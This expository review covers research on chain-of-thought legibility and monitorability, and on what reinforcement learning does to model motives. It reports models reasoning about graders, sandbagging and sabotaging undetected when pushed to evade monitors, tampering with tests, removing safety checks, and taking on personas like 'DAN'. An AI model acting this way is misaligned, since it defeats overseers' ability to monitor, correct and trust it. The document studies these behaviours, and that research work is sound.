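A comparison of frequencies also misses common words that have changed their meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found several of these in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study of models' reasoning about how people grade and monitor them. During its capability training, before any safety training, o3 went from rarely using "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to using them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be checking or scoring its work from outside the scenario in the prompt. The researchers had to read a great many transcripts by hand to notice this,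 whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out at once.

The meaning of "Redwood" changed more loosely. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but OpenAI's models came to use its name for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or safety, much as people call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover. In the five test scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model used the name more often than "OpenAI". A reader who does not know about this broader use will wrongly conclude that the model thought Redwood had built the test.

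Models can also get caught in loops. In one transcript, an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. This repetition seems a very inefficient way to reason, if it helped at all. Rewarding results can still preserve such text, because it reinforces useless phrases in a successful answer along with the steps that mattered.

Schoen has since compared transcripts of o3 from before and after its safety training, and he concludes that safety training produced most of the repetition. Capability training had already shifted the meanings of words and made the grammar odd. A transcript from late in capability training contains the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which is strange but understandable. The long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions" mostly appeared later. He compared only one model, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the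 cause. But if Schoen is right, the repetition, which is the most alien-looking part of o3's reasoning, is poor evidence about the effects of rewarding correct answers.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether o3 is typical. Schoen holds that the meanings of words will drift when models are rewarded for results, unless developers prevent it, though he doesn't claim that models will invent a language from nothing. He cites R1-Zero, whose developers found its reasoning hard to read, and o3 before safety training. He thinks models that reason in tidy English do so largely because their developers trained the reasoning to look that way. The best-documented case is R1, whose developers trained it on corrected examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language.

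The blogger nostalgebraist, who has read a lot of reasoning from many models, thinks o3 is the outlier. He says Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek's models all reason in something close to ordinary English, although several are more capable than o3 and some probably had more reinforcement learning. He finds even R1-Zero much easier to read than o3. He suspects that the starting point matters most. If a model already reasons in clear prose when reinforcement learning begins, little in the training would push it away from that style. OpenAI's later models share some of o3's odd words, but OpenAI may have trained them on o3's transcripts, in which case they are not independent evidence of drift.

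*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, reported a measurement that seemed to support Schoen: even R1 often lapsed into gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the same code with R1 hosted by a different company. Each run used 100 graduate-level science questions with three answers per question, and another language model graded how hard the reasoning was to read.

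| | First host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second host's copy of R1 reasoned more readably and answered more accurately, so the first company had probably set the model up badly. The difference was largest where the original reasoning had been least legible. The first copy got 78% of questions wrong when its chains of thought averaged 7 or more for illegibility, and the second got 48% of those same questions wrong. Jozdien accepted the criticism and agreed that the paper did not adequately support some of its claims. He added, fairly, that gibberish might still help a model somewhat even if clear reasoning would help it more.

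The corrected result means R1 is no longer an example of gibberish, but R1 might still have become unreadable without DeepSeek's two interventions. The evidence from Anthropic's models is ambiguous for a similar reason. Participants in the dispute report that Anthropic used to train the reasoning of its Claude models directly but stopped with Claude 4.5, although the newer models still started from examples of the older models' reasoning. The newer models' clear English could therefore be a result of the earlier training on reasoning, as Schoen can argue, or of a good starting point that survived after that training ended, as nostalgebraist can.

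Nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view has become hard to test, because illegible reasoning is taken as evidence of drift, while legible reasoning can be explained by saying the company may have quietly trained the model to write that way. That explanation is harder to apply given that safety training acted directly on o3's reasoning and apparently made it less readable, so pressure on the text does not reliably make it clear. Still, companies publish so little about their training that it is reasonable to suspect hidden pressure. R1-Zero and o3 are enough to show that rewarding results can leave reasoning harder to read. How often this happens without other pressures is still unknown, and looking at more finished models will not settle it.

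### An experiment to settle it

A suitable experiment would start with several copies of one pretrained model. Some copies would first learn from clear, carefully edited reasoning, others from terse or eccentric reasoning, and the rest would start with no examples, as R1-Zero did. The researchers would then train every copy at length on the same problems, rewarding only correct answers, without grading the reasoning or penalizing length or mixed languages. At regular intervals, readers who did not know which copy they were reading would try to explain what the reasoning meant.

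If drift is the default, the copies that started from clear prose should also become harder to read. If readability depends on the starting point, those copies should stay readable and the eccentric ones should stay eccentric. Running safety training on half the copies afterwards would test Schoen's explanation of the loops. Using several random seeds per condition would help separate a general tendency from an accident, such as which lever a self-play agent happens to choose.

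The experiment should also test whether the strange text affects the model's answers. A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought* expects researchers to find three apparently conflicting results. A model may produce gibberish without using it, use the gibberish but do equally well with a plain substitute, or lose accuracy without the gibberish. Researchers could distinguish these cases by deleting the odd passages from a chain of thought, or translating them into plain English, and then letting the model finish its answer.

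If a model's gibberish can be translated into plain language and the reasoning still works, the model was using a method that people can follow, in words they would not have chosen. Gibberish would be an unhuman method in the full sense only if no plain substitute could replace it. A failed translation would be harder to interpret, because the translator might have misunderstood the passage.

### Clear reasoning that misreports its cause

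A model's chain of thought can be legible but unfaithful, meaning that it does not give the real causes of the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and supported each answer with a coherent argument, though the two arguments could not both be sound. The models leaned the same way systematically, so something other than the stated comparison probably determined their answers. A person who read only one of the arguments would have had no reason to suspect this.

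A chain of thought can be oddly worded and still be faithful. When Schoen and colleagues removed remarks about being in a test from models' chains of thought, the models took more covert actions (withholding or distorting relevant information). Inserting such remarks made covert actions less frequent. The remarks therefore had some influence on what the models did, and a reader who had learned o3's vocabulary could have used them to predict its behavior.

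*Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026) tries to train for faithfulness directly. The researchers add something to a prompt that may sway the answer. One judge sees only the answer and records whether it went the way the addition pushed it. Another sees only the chain of thought and records whether it cites the addition as a reason and commits to that outcome. The model loses reward when the two records disagree, either because the answer moved without the reasoning citing the addition or because the reasoning cites an influence that the answer doesn't show. The method depends heavily on picking cases where the addition actually changes the answer. Otherwise, a model that would have given the same answer anyway could learn to report an influence that the addition never had.

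A language-consistency reward would not help with this, because a false explanation in perfect English earns the full reward. Better translation of o3's private terms would not help either, because readers of a chain of thought need to know whether the computation that produced the answer depended on the words, as well as what the words mean.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI was fairly optimistic about its ability to monitor models' reasoning. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as to write it all in lower case or to avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were failing. Models that struggle to follow such simple instructions would presumably also struggle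 to disguise a plot in their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but reinforcement learning seemed to reduce it. In one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during training.

Six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

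The overview stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. But Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations of monitorability. The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

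By this definition, a model can become harder to monitor by leaving things out, even if its prose stays clear. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, the hiding of one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. On the published evidence, therefore, Astra's decline is not a further stage of o3's drift towards strange words.

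The cause is unclear. A more capable model may do more of a task internally before it writes anything, which would fit OpenAI's point about tasks that need little reasoning. The architecture is another possible cause. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried mainly about the precedent. If other companies extend the technique, models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

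Poor reward design may also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) adds badly specified rewards to the suspected causes, which already included training against a monitor, accidentally letting graders see the reasoning, and reasoning that takes place outside the text. Some of these causes would apply even if every sentence the model wrote were easy to follow.

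### What wording leaves open about goals

Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests is hard to interpret for the same reason. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It may have misbehaved less, but if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could also have come from a chain of thought that revealed less. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

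Schoen and colleagues read chains of thought to find out what goals their models had, and warned that their results depended on being able to read and trust that text. When the wording drifts or the reasoning leaves things out, researchers lose some of that evidence, and they cannot tell from the loss what the missing text would have shown. In one of the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed through o3's capability training, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, yet its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. They could not find the reason for the misconduct by reading the transcripts. R1-Zero's mixed English and Chinese, o3's "watchers" and Astra's omissions are all compatible with a model whose only goal is the right answer, and with one that has some other goal.

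## Language models: what reinforcement learning does to motivations

Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of how reinforcement learning shapes a language model's motivations. Training may select a persona, a human-like character that the model learned from human text and can act out. It may make the model pursue reward, or whatever a grader would score highly. It may produce a mix of drives that each helped in training, such as a drive to make tests pass or to gather resources, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Or it may produce no stable goal, so that the model pursues different things on different occasions.

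Even a nasty persona is human in origin, whereas a tangle of drives could contain ends that nobody would recognise. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) and two colleagues considered a similar list of possibilities for a future system that can do all the work of a research engineer. They estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in its behaviour. Kokotajlo gave the pursuit of reinforcement 50%, and his colleagues gave it 5% and 20%. For proxies, meaning goals that correlated with reward in training, their estimates were 50%, 80% and 50%. The figures can add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals. All three forecasters put the chance that the system would follow different goals in different circumstances at 80% or more.

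The accounts make different predictions once the situation changes:

| What training left | When the grader is easy to fool | When nobody will grade the work |
|---|---|---|
| The persona of a conscientious assistant | Does the task honestly | Does the task honestly |
| Pursuit of good grades | Fools the grader | Unclear: may carry on as if graded, or stop trying |
| A tangle of drives | Depends on which drives the task sets off | Follows the same drives, skilfully and perhaps to no useful end |
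| No stable goal | Varies from run to run | Varies from run to run |

But on a training task where honest work earns full marks, a conscientious assistant and a grade-seeker would write the same answer.

### Why one training record fits several motives

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) describes training as selection among motivations by the behaviour they produce. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the motivations still matter because those that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

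A simplified formula shows what such selection can and cannot do. Suppose that two motivations, *a* and *b*, compete for influence over a model. Their influence starts at $w_a$ and $w_b$, and each round of training multiplies it by the exponential of the reward that the motivation's behaviour earns, $r_a$ or $r_b$. After *n* rounds, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{w_a}{w_b}\, e^{\,n(r_a - r_b)}$$

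If both motivations earn the same reward, the ratio of their influence never changes, so a conscientious persona that starts with 100 times the influence of grade-seeking keeps that lead. But if grade-seeking earns just 0.01 more per round, because the grader occasionally rewards a trick, the two have equal influence after about 460 rounds. The outcome therefore depends on how much influence each motivation starts with and how often the grader rewards something other than good work. The formula is only a sketch, because real training doesn't track each motivation separately.

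The main argument for expecting grade-seeking, as Kokotajlo sets it out, is that a model aiming at anything except reinforcement will sometimes score lower than one aiming only at reinforcement, and training will correct it each time. He replies that such cases may be rare, that training has a finite number of steps, and that something easier to learn may correlate perfectly with reward.

The persona account mostly concerns where a model's motivations start. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many authors and characters, and later training makes one of them the default. Kokotajlo cites an experiment suggesting that models are more likely to hack their rewards if they were trained on documents claiming that models do so. If this account is right, a future system might take its goals from science fiction about AI.

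*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post about DeepSeek's R1 and similar models, argues that reinforcement learning moves a model only a little from its human starting point. A base model can learn to reason like a reasoning model from a few megabytes of that model's transcripts, which is far less data than the file that stores the base model's own knowledge. The author estimates that R1 was trying its hardest at mathematics within ten steps of a 10,000-step run and spent the rest learning which techniques work. Few people in human-written text work hard at mathematics problems as part of a secret plan, so the author thinks training is unlikely to select such a character by accident. These considerations lowered the author's estimate of the probability that the first AIs able to speed up safety research tenfold will be schemers, from about 25% to about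 15%.

The same point about information is also a reason to worry. If a model already contains thousands of characters, training needs very little information to pick out one of them, and that character could be a villain.

### Rewarding bad advice

Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of code examples with security holes. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested whether reward alone could produce the same result.

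Researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on requests for code and for advice about health, law and car maintenance. A grader rewarded some models for inaccurate answers and others for accurate ones. The researchers then gave each model 44 prompts on other subjects, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. In many of the training domains, rewarding inaccurate answers made models significantly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training.

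A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The chains of thought fit this explanation. Those of the original o3-mini often included reminders that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training on bad advice, the model sometimes took on another role, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT", or "DAN", a character that users ask ChatGPT to play to get round its rules.

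The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice and insecure code, then looked for what had changed inside them. One version, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen after fine-tuning, and took the top 1,000. They then added each feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave, and subtracted it from those of the misaligned versions to see whether they would behave better.

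The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm, including one that responds to long satirical passages of bad advice.

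This suggests how training on one kind of bad advice can affect a model's other answers. The training strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including a character who would give it. That character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending a bank robbery. The motives that appeared in these models were therefore bad but entirely human, because people had written the villains and satirists that the models drew on.

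The change was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 200 or fewer examples of secure code suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour fell but stayed slightly above their original level.

However, the method was biased towards human explanations. The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations as it processed pretraining text, because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. A motive that first arose in later training would have had no feature of its own and could have appeared only as a mixture of older ones. Wang and colleagues say that longer training may require other tools. But in this brief fine-tuning run, one old feature could switch the behaviour on and off, which is still good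 evidence that the model was reusing something it had already learned.

### Cheating at tests

Developers accidentally reward cheating more often than they reward bad medical advice, so Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests meant to check its code. The grader did not detect the tampering, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating.

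All of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating models were more deceptive than the comparison models. They were more likely to claim results from tools they did not have and to remove a safety check that got in the way of their objective. The cheating version of GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, though the o3-mini version did not. Despite scoring 0% on the main test, the cheating GPT-4o had a somewhat more active toxic persona feature than its comparison model.

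A persona can also explain this, if the character is a corner-cutter rather than a criminal. A drive to produce something that looks finished, or a habit of giving graders what they check for, can explain it too. The experiment shows that the dishonesty spread beyond coding tests, but not which of these motives caused it to spread. A test built to detect malice did not detect any of them.

### Reasoning about the grader

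Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked what o3 reasoned about and how it behaved during the part of its capability training where they traced the changing meaning of words like "watchers". They were looking for metagaming, a term taken from tabletop games, where players metagame by choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. A model metagames when it reasons about how somebody might score or monitor it, even though the scenario it was given does not mention this. This still counts as metagaming if the model is wrong about the grader or unsure whether it is in training, in a test or working for a real user.

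Metagaming became more common over the run, both in tests of good conduct and in tests of engineering skill. A narrower measure, how often the model remarked that it was in a test of its alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the conduct tests, although the training included no such tests, and stayed at zero in the engineering tests. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the rise in metagaming, because in a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

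Some of the model's reasoning was explicitly about how it would be graded. In one scenario, the model has filled in a private survey and must give a copy to a safety board, which may refuse it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The model considered which answers would earn the highest final reward and wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." In other cases, it searched its files for a grader it assumed existed.

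The model's conduct changed much less consistently. Misconduct showed no significant net change in the survey scenario, but in many of the other conduct tests it rose or stayed at a similarly high level. Schoen and Nitishinskaya never found the model taking on a misaligned persona like those in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and it showed no misalignment on a set of questions designed to bring out emergent misalignment. This is consistent with the persona account, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the run, so training had seldom rewarded the model for behaving like a villain or a cheat.

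The researchers then compared the model at the end of this training with the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that cannot be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| A quiz where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Logs that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

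Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the fall in log falsification. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. They were still working on a way to tell which explanation is right. In the quiz, both metagaming and deliberate underperformance increased, and the released model seemed at least partly concerned about what would happen to its deployment or its abilities.

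They also warn that it may be hard to tell whether metagaming serves a terminal or an instrumental goal. A model whose terminal goal is high marks would think about graders, but a helpful model might also do so to work out what an unclear task requires, and a model with a secret aim would do so to avoid detection. When the researchers reversed the quiz, so that a *low* score would block the model's release, the model's reasoning about being in an evaluation no longer increased over training. The increase appeared only where doing badly might benefit the model. That looks more like a means the model uses when it is relevant than a fixed preoccupation, although the evidence comes from a single scenario.

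One commenter on the post about R1 cites this same run of o3 as evidence against the post's optimism, saying that the model tried to guess its reward "to a truly absurd degree". The post's author replied that the examples came from scenarios that push a model towards scheming, and agreed to limit the claim to regular training environments. Metagaming occurs in ordinary use, but rarely. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model showed no awareness in any of these cases that it was in real use.

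### Failures with no goal behind them

Every account so far assumes that a misbehaving model is pursuing something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the alternative, that models often fail because they are inconsistent. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

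$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

with the sums running over all questions *i*. It runs from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where none is.

Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent errors were in Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still less consistent, though about as accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

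Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

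Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would be strange in a different way from a chess engine's play, because their results would be as hard to predict as the steps leading to them.

The measure can make a definite wrong aim look like noise, however. Take a question with four options, and two models that each choose the right one 70% of the time. When the first is wrong, it picks evenly among the other three. When the second is wrong, it always picks B. Using squared error, one of the versions that the team ran, the calculation is as follows:

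| | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread over three options | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Errors always B | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |

The second model makes the same error whenever it goes wrong, but it goes wrong only some of the time, so most of its error counts as variance. An agent that sabotaged its work in the same way in three runs out of ten would get a similar score. High error-incoherence therefore rules out a wrong goal that the model pursues every time, but not one that it pursues only sometimes.

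The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models get better at everything else. They did not test that case, which is the one that matters for reward hacking. They do show that many failures of current models can be explained without a hidden motive, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a goal from one bizarre transcript.

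### Consistent answers to odd questions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by asking models what they prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these and told them to choose one, with no other reply allowed. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. If outcome *x* has average utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the probability of choosing it over *y* is

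$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 1 in average utility and a variance of 0.5 for each outcome, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

The more capable the model, the better this formula fitted its choices. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, was below 1%. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are more consistent than a hot mess would give, but the two studies measured different things. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes on a hard science question.

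Some of the preferences were disturbing. By Mazeika and colleagues' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They got these exchange rates by fitting a curve for each group *X*,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where *N* is the number of lives, and finding the numbers at which two curves give equal utility. If the two groups share the same slope *a*, the rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. A rate of ten to one then needs a gap of 2.3 between the curves if the slope is 1, but only 0.23 if the slope is 0.1. A model that pays little attention to the numbers can therefore appear to hold extreme views about the value of lives on the strength of a slight preference between countries.

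The forced choice may even create that preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on both a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The model ranked the countries on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that their preferences were equal or that it depends. When asked directly what they preferred, the models gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

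Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that a model may deny any preference between nationalities when asked outright, and they regard the pattern across many forced choices as more revealing than the denial. Prejudiced people can also deny preferences that show in their choices. Adding a neutral option doesn't settle whether the model is indifferent or has learned the polite answer, so a better test is whether the preference affects anything else the model does.

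Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven newer models. They first confirmed that the models' forced choices were consistent, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. They told it that if it won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without being told the prize.

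| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

Offering models the prizes they said they preferred made no reliable difference to how well they wrote. The models could write better, because they did when urged to, and they wrote worse for a generally harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may reflect safety training more than the models' own rankings. A person might not write a better essay for a hypothetical donation either. But anyone who wants to treat the exchange rates as goals now has to show that they are, because a goal should influence what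 a system does, and here the rankings did not.

The rankings don't look like a product of reinforcement learning either. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, which they suspect is because companies pretrain on much the same text. Some of the patterns also resembled human ones. GPT-4o discounted future money along the same kind of curve that people do, and valuing some nationalities above others is a human vice too.

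### Whether wanting a good grade is unhuman

Of the motives these experiments suggest, the pursuit of good grades is the most likely to have come from reward. Models can learn villainous characters and prejudices from pretraining, but o3's preoccupation with graders grew during reinforcement learning. If a model came to want high scores for their own sake, would that be an unhuman goal?

There is a good case that the motivations reinforcement learning can give a model are not unhuman. Many students want good marks more than knowledge, and o3's speculation about hidden tests resembles a student asking whether something will be in the exam. Kokotajlo compares a system that seeks reward to a company obsessed with its share price and to a person addicted to drugs. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares unintended preferences that take few resources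 to satisfy with human hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food, which is not an aligned motive but is fairly cheap to satisfy today. The post argues that a similar desire in an AI is not intrinsically dangerous, but becomes dangerous if the AI's best way to satisfy it is to get around its developers' control. It therefore proposes that developers simply satisfy the desire.

The case for saying yes starts from the same comparisons, which Kokotajlo also lists as evidence *against* the hypothesis, because addicts are unusual and most people do not care chiefly about their own reinforcement. The student wants the mark to get a job, please a parent or beat a friend, and will usually give it up to help someone who is badly hurt. A system that wanted only its score would be unlike anyone who has lived. It would have no other goal to weigh against the score, which a program computes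 and the system may never see, and it might go on wanting the score after training had ended and no score existed.

Both answers seem partly right, because wanting a grade is a human goal but wanting nothing else would not be. The practical question is therefore what other motives a grade-seeking model has and whether they ever outweigh the grade. A high rate of metagaming does not reveal that. To find out, researchers would have to offer the model a higher score for doing something it otherwise avoids, make sure it believed the offer, and vary the size of the increase.

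## Oversight experiments: checking work one would not have produced

Developers who cannot tell what goals a model has can still inspect its work. Grandmasters who failed to find AlphaZero's moves could often understand them after seeing the calculations. If people can generally judge solutions they could not have found, unhuman methods make AI systems only a little harder to oversee.

The difficulty depends on whether the overseer is checking a plan or a result, such as a won game or a finished proof. A reader can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones without knowing why anyone thought of it. To check a plan before anyone acts on it, the overseer must predict where each step will lead. People base such predictions on their experience of similar plans, and an unhuman plan resembles few they have seen. Commentators could not judge AlphaGo's move 37 when it appeared, though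 they could later see that AlphaGo had won the game.

Vingean uncertainty does not help much here, because it depends on knowing the system's goal, and an overseer reviews a plan partly because they are not sure what that goal is.

Checking results has limits too. It comes too late if the action is irreversible, and the measure of success may be wrong. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that a high-scoring strategy nobody understands could be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that leads to unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what the developers wanted. Go avoids this problem because its rules define winning, so a strategy that reliably wins must be good.

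### Solutions that people struggled to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured how training a model for correct answers affects the people who check them. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

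For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were valid, allowing 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, and took longer to judge them. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

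The model's work became hard to check even though the judges could presumably have solved most of these problems with more time. This happened even though the model was rewarded for correct answers, which were exactly what the developers wanted.

To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The next verifier also trains on these wrong solutions, so similar errors are less likely to convince it.

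Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution *z* to problem *x* is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's verdict. Ideally, the helpful prover *h* and the verifier would satisfy two conditions:

$$c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every problem } x$$

$$c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every prover } \pi' \text{ of the same kind}$$

The first, completeness, means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. The second, soundness, means that no comparable prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Real models only approximate these conditions.

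After several rounds of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could judge the model's solutions before training, even though the prover now solved many more problems. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as it would have if the model had been trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, it has to work out how much paint will cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It sets up the right division but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the customers buy four gallons instead of three. People also became worse over the rounds at spotting its errors. That finding comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

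The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, unreadable provers. When the two had equal power, the verifier did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems.

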